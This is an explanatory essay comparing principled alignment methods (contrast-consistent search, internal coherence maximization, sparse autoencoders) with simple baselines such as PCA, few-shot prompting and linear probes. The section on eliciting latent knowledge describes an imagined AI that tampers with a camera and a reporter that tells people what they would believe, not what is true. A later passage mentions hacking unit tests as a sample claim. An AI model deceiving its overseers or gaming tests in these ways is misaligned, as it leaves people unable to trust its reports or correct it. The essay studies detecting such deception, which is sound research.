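# When principled objectives lose to simple baselines in alignment research

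## What counts as a principled objective and what counts as a simple baseline

In the original version of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues based a training loss on the logical properties of truth and used it to extract answers to yes-no questions from language models' internal states, with an average accuracy of 71.2%. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that makes no assumptions about truth or logic, scored 69.2%.

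Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the neighbouring field of interpretability studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Researchers in both fields often begin designing a method by arguing for what properties its target must have. One such argument is that truth must be consistent, so a search for truth inside a model should look for something consistent. A principled objective is a training loss or procedure derived from an argument like this rather than found by trial and error. A simple baseline is a generic method that is easy to run and uses little or none of the argument. Researchers run it to find out how much the argument improves the results, and in several well-documented cases the improvement was very small.

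### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into small pieces (tokens) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, computes 5,120 numbers per token at every layer. A single one of these numbers rarely means anything a person could name. Many interpretability researchers expect a feature such as "this statement is true" to correspond to a direction, which means that a fixed weighted sum of all the numbers is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent.

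A linear probe is a classifier of this form. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold, so the only real choice is how to set the weights. The usual method, logistic regression, adjusts them step by step until the probabilities they yield fit a set of labeled examples as well as possible. Difference in means uses the same labels but calculates the weights in one step, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements, $\mu^-$, from the average activation of the true ones, $\mu^+$. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the resulting vector, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, as its candidate for the direction of truth.

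Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 5,120. Two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two false statements have (0, 2) and (2, 4), which average to (1, 3). The difference is (3, −1), so the probe scores a statement by tripling its first number and subtracting its second. The true average scores 10 and the false average scores 0, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 5. A new statement with activation (3, 2) scores 7, so the probe classifies it as true.

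Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, called the top principal component. On the same four points that direction is roughly (1, 0.12), and the true and false statements fall on opposite sides of the average. But PCA doesn't determine which side is true, so someone has to settle that separately, usually with a few labels. PCA also separates the statements only because these four points happen to vary most along a direction that tracks truth. In real models, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along the top two components on clean, simple datasets, while on some messier ones the top components tended to capture other things, such as sentence structure.

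Probes only read activations, while steering changes them as the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of a direction, to see whether the output changes. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along their truth directions, LLaMA models treated false statements in the prompt as true and true ones as false. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can score well on a feature that accompanies truth in the data but that the model never uses when it judges a statement.

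### Asking and voting

Some baselines only prompt the model and don't use its internals. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts a few examples with answers before the question, and those answers don't have to be correct. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses one variant with random labels and another, called bootstrapping, in which the labels are the model's own predictions from the previous round. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of task it is and what an answer looks like.

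Majority vote means collecting several answers to the same question and keeping the most common one. The answers can come from different people or from repeated samples of one model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses the majority of four human judgements as the correct label for one of its test sets. Several of the training methods used for comparison in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Voting removes scattered errors but not errors that most of the voters share.

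### Scores and shifts

Accuracy depends on the choice of threshold, which makes it an awkward way to compare detectors. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the four-statement example, the true statements score 8 and 12 and the false ones score −2 and 2. Both true statements score above both false ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the false statement at 2 had scored 9 instead, one of the four true-false pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would drop to 0.75.

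A method that scores well on data like its training data may still fail on other data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks for this by using data that differ systematically from the training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where accuracy stayed above 92%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran OOD tests on detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes that detect attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, still describes robustness to distribution shift as a difficult problem, both for probes and for classifiers built from whole language models.

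### Principled and simple compared with what

Whether a method counts as principled or simple depends on what it is compared with. Logistic regression is the simple option when compared with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry (an SAE latent) matches a concept the model uses. It is the principled option when compared with a difference in means, because it minimises an explicit loss over many steps, while a difference in means only subtracts one average from another. Burns and colleagues instead use it as a ceiling. They give it the correct labels, which their own method does not use, to estimate how well a probe could do with full information.

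A simple method can also be justified after the fact. Marks and Tegmark give a geometrical argument for difference in means, a method someone could have tried just because it is easy. EleutherAI, a research group, makes a similar point about PCA as Burns and colleagues applied it. The procedure looks unmotivated, but it implicitly favours directions on which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. A method with a good justification still counts as a baseline if nobody needed the justification to arrive at it.

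People also disagree about whether linear probes count as interpretability, which affects what a probe's win shows. In the comments on Smith and colleagues' results, Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier, with nobody examining the direction it found, should count as a baseline from outside interpretability. If so, a probe that beats an SAE is some evidence against the usefulness of interpretability generally. Someone who counts probes as interpretability would conclude only that one interpretability tool had beaten another.

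### Three kinds of losing

Researchers speak of a method "losing" to a baseline when any of three rather different things has happened.

A principled objective loses most plainly when it scores worse than the baseline. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs underperformed linear probes on the harmful-intent task, even though the probes required much less compute. Based on this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

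A principled objective also loses, though less badly, when it only ties with a simple baseline and needs much more compute. Wen and colleagues devised internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent as a whole according to a model. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports close to the same accuracy on several of the same datasets using variations on few-shot prompting and simple fine-tuning. ICM checks each new label against all the labels so far, so its compute grows with the square of the number of examples, while that of the simple methods grows linearly. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end GPUs, ICM took hours to label 256 examples. The most compute-intensive prompting method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

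A principled objective can also lose by scoring well for a reason other than the one given, which a table of final scores can easily hide. The best-known example is probably the loss that Burns and colleagues derived from the logic of truth. They ran both that loss and PCA on contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each of two opposite answers. The small gap between the results suggests that most of the performance came from the pairs. Detecting this kind of loss requires removing the principled part, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the score changes.

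This is arguably the worst of the three for safety, even though the method works. A method that needs too many resources may later need fewer, and one that scores badly on one task may not score badly on another. But when a method succeeds for a reason unrelated to the argument for it, its success doesn't support that argument, which researchers hoped to rely on in situations where they have no scores.

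### Why safety researchers want arguments at all

Most machine learning research doesn't rely on principled objectives. A researcher tries whatever looks promising, measures it on held-out examples with known answers and keeps what works. In the same comment thread that Marks joined, a reader complained that one of the SAE team's training penalties looked ad hoc. A co-author replied that ad hoc training procedures have a long history of performing surprisingly well, provided that the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader agreed but doubted that the metrics in question did so.

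Some intended uses of safety methods have no such evaluation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show, and people judge the predicted video. A plan that tampers with the camera can look just as good as one that protects the diamond. The developers would like to add a reporter, a component that answers questions about what is really happening in the vault, but can train it only on situations simple enough for a person to be sure of the answer.

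Two different reporters would score perfectly in that training. One, the direct translator, converts what the predicting model has worked out into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. As long as people judge the training situations correctly, the two agree on every example, so their losses are identical. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, and people cannot reliably label those situations. Christiano and colleagues therefore proceed by argument, though they expect experiments to matter eventually, once a strategy has survived the simple cases. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a conceivable world in which it fails, and the failure counts however unlikely that world is.

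Burns and colleagues treated the same difficulty as an empirical problem. If human raters cannot tell a convincing error from a correct answer, training on their ratings will reward the error, so the signal for truth has to come from another source. Truth has a structure that few other features of a model are likely to share (a statement and its negation cannot both be true), and researchers can search for that structure without labels. In a companion post on the paper's place in a wider plan for alignment, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits...*, Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might even recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Wen and colleagues start from a similar premise, that high-quality human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities.

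A principled objective is attractive even when it scores worse on a benchmark, because a sound argument for it would also cover the questions that nobody can check. A linear probe fitted to human labels offers no such assurance even if it wins every available test, because it might be a human simulator, which predicts what people would say rather than what is true. But if the argument for a principled objective is mistaken, there may be no warning of that either. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. With no correct labels from the real setting, the detector's inadequacy could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing on data that reproduce the expected difficulties, such as a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth, or a training set in which nearly every example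 has the same label.

A test of that sort is a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built one by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, for which they knew the correct answers. On Bob's hard questions, the models' own outputs had an average AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the best probe and 0.80 for the same models answering hard questions as Alice. So the activations held a good deal of correct information that the outputs did not. But Bob's errors follow rules that the experimenters wrote, and it again takes an argument to conclude that a probe that works on those errors would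 also work on errors nobody designed.

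## Finding truth by logical consistency, compared with principal components

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, uses a language model and a list of yes-no questions without answers to produce a linear probe that can answer more questions of the same kind.

### How CCS works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* first turns each question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

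The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Only the second difference matters, so CCS removes the first by normalising the two groups separately. It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. Suppose that along some direction the word "yes" adds 10, "no" adds nothing, a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. The pair for "Are cats mammals?" then has the values 11 and −1. The pair for "Is 22+59=237?", where the answer is no, has 9 and 1. The "yes" average is 10 and the "no" average is 0, so the normalised pairs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where 1 marks the true text and −1 the false one.

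Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the normalised activations of the "yes" and "no" texts for question $i$. A linear probe with weights $\theta$ and a constant $c$ converts each into a probability that the text is true:

$$p_i^{\text{yes}} = \sigma(\theta \cdot a_i + c), \qquad p_i^{\text{no}} = \sigma(\theta \cdot b_i + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $c$ to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

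$$\underbrace{\left[p_i^{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_i^{\text{no}})\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p_i^{\text{yes}},\, p_i^{\text{no}}\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two of 0.9 give a loss of 1.45. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss.

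CCS answers "yes" to a question when the average of $p_i^{\text{yes}}$ and $1 - p_i^{\text{no}}$ is above 0.5. This is equivalent to $p_i^{\text{yes}}$ being greater than $p_i^{\text{no}}$, and so to $\theta \cdot (a_i - b_i)$ being positive. The PCA baseline also classifies a question by the sign of $\theta \cdot (a_i - b_i)$, with the top principal component of the differences as $\theta$. The two methods therefore differ only in how they choose the direction $\theta$. Neither determines which sign means "yes", so Burns and colleagues try both assignments and report the higher accuracy.

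The loss is based on the paper's argument that few other features share truth's structure. For example, both halves of a pair have the same topic, so it seems that a feature tracking topic couldn't give them opposite scores.

### The original comparison

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Besides PCA, they tried a clustering variant, which looks for a direction along which the differences $a_i - b_i$ form two tight groups.

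| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 69.2% | 4.7 |
| Clustering variant | 69.8% | 4.3 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with correct labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The standard deviations measure how much accuracy varies with the wording of the prompt, not the uncertainty in the averages. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of an average at no more than about 0.8 points, so a two-point gap is probably more than noise. But an appendix table for the same setting lists 70.1% for PCA and 70.2% for clustering, which reduces the gap to about one point. On T0, the excluded model, the gap was much larger, with CCS scoring 77.6% and PCA 58.9%.

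CCS's best-known advantage is its robustness to wrong answers in the prompt, and the baselines shared most of it. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd wrong answers before each question, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The clustering variant rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, and PCA fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. It isn't clear that the wrong answers caused the zero-shot drop, since correct answers in the same position had a similar effect.

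*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites the researcher Scott Emmons's reading of the comparison. Emmons pointed out that the two baselines, PCA and clustering, reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of that accuracy. Those percentages slightly overstate how close the baselines come to CCS, because guessing already scores 50%. PCA achieves 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing, and clustering achieves 93%. Emmons's conclusion still seems right for this experiment.

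### Consistency inside the baseline

However, as EleutherAI pointed out, PCA on contrast pairs implicitly favours consistency too, and a short derivation shows why. For any direction $\theta$, let $X$ be the score $\theta \cdot a_i$ of a "yes" text and $Y$ the score $\theta \cdot b_i$ of the matching "no" text. PCA chooses the direction of unit length along which $X - Y$ varies most. By the standard formula for the variance of a difference,

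$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Normalisation has already made the averages of $X$ and $Y$ zero, so this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first part is large when scores are far from zero, and the second is large when a text and its opposite have scores of opposite sign. A pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. A pair with scores of 2 and 2 is confident but inconsistent, and contributes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI.

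CCS and PCA are two versions of the same idea, so their near-tie is evidence that the particular loss CCS uses adds little, but much weaker evidence that consistency adds little.

PCA is the looser version, because a large enough confidence part can make up for having no consistency. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated along one direction, each with a variance of 9, and perfectly opposed along another, each with a variance of 4. The totals are 9 + 9 = 18 and 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so PCA wrongly ranks the first direction higher, even though only the second is consistent.

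How well principal component analysis (PCA) compares with contrast-consistent search (CCS) seems to depend on where activations are read. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. With activations read at the answer itself, CCS and PCA scored within a percentage point of each other on the five datasets where CCS was reliable. With activations read at the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to 56%, 51% and 53% on three of those datasets, where the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The truth direction was still among the principal components, but it ranked second or fourth. Burns and colleagues read activations at the answer, so their comparison may have been unusually favourable to PCA.

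### Probes with random weights

The original paper compares CCS with prompting and with other trained directions, but not with an untrained one. Fabien Roger later added this control by testing probes left at their random starting weights, which averaged 75% on some easy datasets. The scoring rule partly explains this result, because it takes the better of the two possible assignments and so never gives less than 50%. But such a high score also suggests that, on those datasets, many directions carry some information about the answer.

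Roger used only two models, and only datasets on which a supervised probe scored at least 90%, so these figures don't carry over to harder tasks. CCS was still clearly better than random. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as the minimum baseline in their experiments.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained twenty probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly. With UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. This seems to count against the claim that few features resemble truth, but Burns reasonably replied that if the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will fit between them, and all twenty probes may be dividing the questions in the same way.

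### Any feature can have zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, challenged the argument for the loss more directly. They proved that for every way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe has zero CCS loss.

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives the "yes" text the probability $h$ and the "no" text the probability $1 - h$. The two add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero as well. The probe then answers each question according to $h$. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ such rules, and all of them, including the one that gives the true answers, have zero loss.

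A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe, replacing both of its probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions without changing the loss. The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may exist without training finding them, and that a linear probe may be unable to express them. In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should be on the other side, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge and little else. Restricting the probe to linear functions is also a limited safeguard, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training texts when there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation.

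### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds the wrong features by adding some to film reviews. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, whether each review was positive or negative. In a random half of the pairs, they added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts, and in the rest they added "Shed". Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did the same from many of its starting points, in some cases separating the two words with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with correct labels still classified sentiment well, so the information about sentiment had not been lost.

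A second experiment used something more plausible than adding "Banana" to the data. Each prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the probes were tracking her beliefs. The probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

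In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, but it never included her opinion on the question being tested. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means were accurate on both kinds of text.

The effects varied by dataset and model. On a dataset of topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answer despite "Banana" and "Shed". A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant than Chinchilla, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear result. They also reported results from all 50 of their random starting points, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten. This could make CCS look more erratic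 than it is, but it doesn't explain why PCA failed in the same way on the film reviews. These results fit the view that all these methods find the most prominent feature after normalisation, which is sometimes truth. Canavan and colleagues later included CCS in their stress tests of unsupervised methods.

### Do the banana probes satisfy the loss?

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post raised a basic objection to the experiment. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" gives both texts the same probability and has the highest possible consistency loss. If CCS learned that probe, it must have failed to minimise its loss, and the result would have nothing to do with the theorem.

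A co-author replied that CCS had learned a different probe. The probe outputs 1 for a text that says "positive" and ends in "Banana", and 0 for the matching text that says "negative". For "Shed" it does the reverse. Its output is an exclusive or (XOR) of the added word and the label. The probe has zero loss, as in the theorem, and it sorts the reviews by which word was added. Subtracting the averages removes the label but leaves this combination.

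The reply depends on the surprising claim that the language model already has a direction for the XOR of the added word and the label, as well as a direction for each. A linear probe cannot compute the XOR from the two separate directions. The commenter found the claim very hard to believe, ran experiments to disprove it, and reported that the co-author had been right. A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* adds that truth is itself an XOR in this set-up. The label "positive" is true of a good review and "negative" is true of a bad one, so truth combines the review's sentiment with the label, and the banana probe has the same logical form as the probe Burns and colleagues wanted.

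Roger's results give a separate reason to doubt that CCS probes have low loss. On questions outside the training set, the probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that answers 0.4 to everything, which has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 under the original formula. They often gave a text and its opposite probabilities that were both high or both low, but still gave the right one the higher probability. Burns replied that this matters less for an unsupervised method, because researchers can include the questions they care about in the training data. That is a fair defence of CCS as a tool, but if the probes are accurate on new questions while violating consistency, then consistency is a poor explanation of their accuracy.

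### How many features resemble truth?

Burns's broader hope allowed for features other than truth to have low loss. If a model has just a handful of truth-like features, researchers could list them all and use a little extra information to pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding further logical constraints to the loss would not exclude them.

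This is the main point of disagreement, and neither side has settled it by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show CCS finding the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They reported the failure and mostly kept their view, at 90–95% confidence. Another commenter questioned whether Chinchilla was a suitable test, since a model trained only to imitate human text may have no beliefs of its own to find. The team still put the chance that CCS will not directly help alignment strategies above 95%, and the chance that the same is true of consistency-based methods in general at about 70%.

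### Rebuilding CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Other researchers have tried to fix the method. Laurito and colleagues (2024) grouped similar activations before normalising them, to remove features such as an inserted opinion. This improved the accuracy of both CCS and PCA in several settings. Belrose and colleagues (2024) added a term that favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score.

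Schouten and Bloem started by removing each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term is meant to prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, so they blocked that solution by other means, fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions along which the training data did not vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone still never exceeded 77%, so the confidence term must do something besides preventing that solution.

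The confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. Probabilities near 0 or 1 require scores far from zero, and a direction of fixed length produces such scores only if activations vary a lot along it. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, which is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes trained with only the consistency term barely overlapped with the top components. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so the consistency term is small regardless of what the direction represents. The confidence term, which contributes most to CCS's accuracy, therefore also makes CCS resemble PCA.

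Schouten and Bloem concluded that a probe should be consistent relative to how much its scores vary. If $X$ and $Y$ are opposed, they cancel when added, so the variance of $X + Y$ should be well below the sum of their separate variances. The difference between the two is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X + Y) - \left[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)\right] = 2E[XY]$$

Minimising this keeps the consistency part of the PCA decomposition and discards the confidence part. In the earlier example, the direction with unrelated scores now gets 0 and the direction with opposed scores gets −8, so the method correctly picks the second. Finding the best direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. At the full stop, on the three datasets where PCA had collapsed, the new method scored 93%, 99% and 93%, about the same as CCS.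 Where CCS's results varied widely between runs, the new method scored between CCS's best and worst runs.

The calculation also ranks the directions and gives each an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it separates the pairs. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first direction tracked whether an answer described something bad or good. Given "The host served dinner to his guests", the guests going hungry scored 3.2 and the guests being gracious scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Nobody had inserted a distractor into this dataset, and Schouten and Bloem needed to inspect examples and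 use the correct labels to tell which direction was closer to truth.

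## Training on a model's own coherent labels, compared with simple prompting

Wen and colleagues agreed with Farquhar and colleagues that logical consistency alone is too weak a requirement, because many features besides truth satisfy it. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), keeps a consistency requirement and adds another, that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM also works with words instead of activations. It uses a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to label claims "True" or "False". Researchers then put those labels in a prompt as examples, or fine-tune the model on them.

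### How ICM scores a set of labels

Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

For each claim, the prompt contains all the other claims with their labels, and $P$ is the probability the model then gives to the label $y_i$. The sum is close to zero when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises.

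Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The labels False, True, False, True fit the ordinary idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three, the sum of the log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. The labels True, False, False, True fit no familiar idea, and if each gets a probability of 0.4, the sum is −3.67.

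Labelling everything True is also very predictable. With probabilities of 0.95 the sum is −0.21, the best of the three, although claims 1 and 2 contradict each other. The full score therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The researcher supplies the rules for what counts as a contradiction, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which makes the penalty rather small. In the example, the all-True labels still score higher, at −10.3 − 4 = −14.3 (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice), compared with −21.1 for the sensible labels. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

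### How the search adds and revises labels

ICM cannot check every possible set of labels, so it searches for a good one:

1. Choose a few claims at random, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label. Strongly favour unlabelled claims that share a logical rule with labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest of the set.
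4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest $U$.
5. Keep the new set if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by an amount $d$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$. Then return to step 2.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers $U$ by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 33% at the hundredth. Early mistakes do less damage because the search can revisit them. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

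### The reported match with correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer is correct for questions that attract common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two.

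| Task | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on human or correct labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human judgement each) | 53.0% |

Without any examples, the base models scored 48%, 60% and 50%. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment using a file with the correct labels deleted, and one co-author replicated the findings on another model with separate code.

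ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. It failed because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun. ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent enough for it to use without instruction.

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of the method. Without the consistency rules, the best runs were often about as good, but more runs collapsed into giving every claim the same label. On Alpaca this happened almost every time. For comparison, they showed the base model examples with correct labels, with human labels, and with randomly altered labels that were as accurate as ICM's, but not with purely random labels or with labels the model had predicted without ICM's search. These missing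 baselines matter because a base model that scores 50% without examples may know the answers but not recognise the task.

Commenters on Wen and colleagues' announcement raised doubts early. One who had called the result "very exciting" later added that follow-up experiments had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another person replicating the work thought consistency was a much larger factor.

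### Three simpler algorithms

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published those follow-up experiments. They dropped ICM's score and search and tested its other ingredients separately.

Random few-shot prompting takes examples from the training set, labels a random half of them True and the rest False, and puts them before the question. The answer is whichever of the two words the model assigns the higher probability.

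Enforced consistency starts from the model's own predictions and removes the contradictions. For each GSM8K problem, the algorithm finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct. If the model rates that solution more likely to be correct than incorrect, the algorithm labels it and any others that reach the same number True, and the rest False. Otherwise, it labels them all False. For Alpaca, the algorithm compares "A is better than B" with "B is better than A" and labels the higher-scoring claim True.

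Bootstrapped few-shot prompting starts with predictions the model makes without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues put eight of these (half True, half False) into prompts to label new claims, then put 128 of the new labels into the final prompts. Further rounds added one or two percentage points at most. Keeping only the most confident predictions also made little difference after several rounds.

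The results varied a lot by dataset. The fourth dataset, from the original paper, asks which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Dataset | Random labels in the prompt | Bootstrapping | Fine-tuning on consistent predictions made without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 10 points better than no examples; limit near 61%, against 68% with correct labels | Needs at least two rounds to help much | Almost matches correct labels |
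| TruthfulQA | About 13 points better than no examples | Improves with each round | Falls short of correct labels |
| Alpaca | Within 1 point of correct labels, with a single example | Little left to gain | Almost matches correct labels |
| Blog authors | Worse than no examples | One round matches correct labels | Not tested |

Shrivastava and colleagues reported how much of the gap between accuracy without examples and accuracy with correct labels each method closed. On GSM8K, for instance, random labels gained roughly 10 of a possible 17 points. In their main comparison, random labels closed 53–93% of the gap with prompting alone, and 62–96% when they fine-tuned the model on the resulting predictions. Bootstrapping with enforced consistency closed 83–100% with prompting alone and 91–99% with fine-tuning.

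The simple methods also need much less computation. ICM must run the model at least about $n^2/2$ times to label $n$ claims, or about 33,000 times for 256 claims and 2.1 million times for 2,048, the size of the Alpaca training set. Bootstrapping needs one run per claim in each round.

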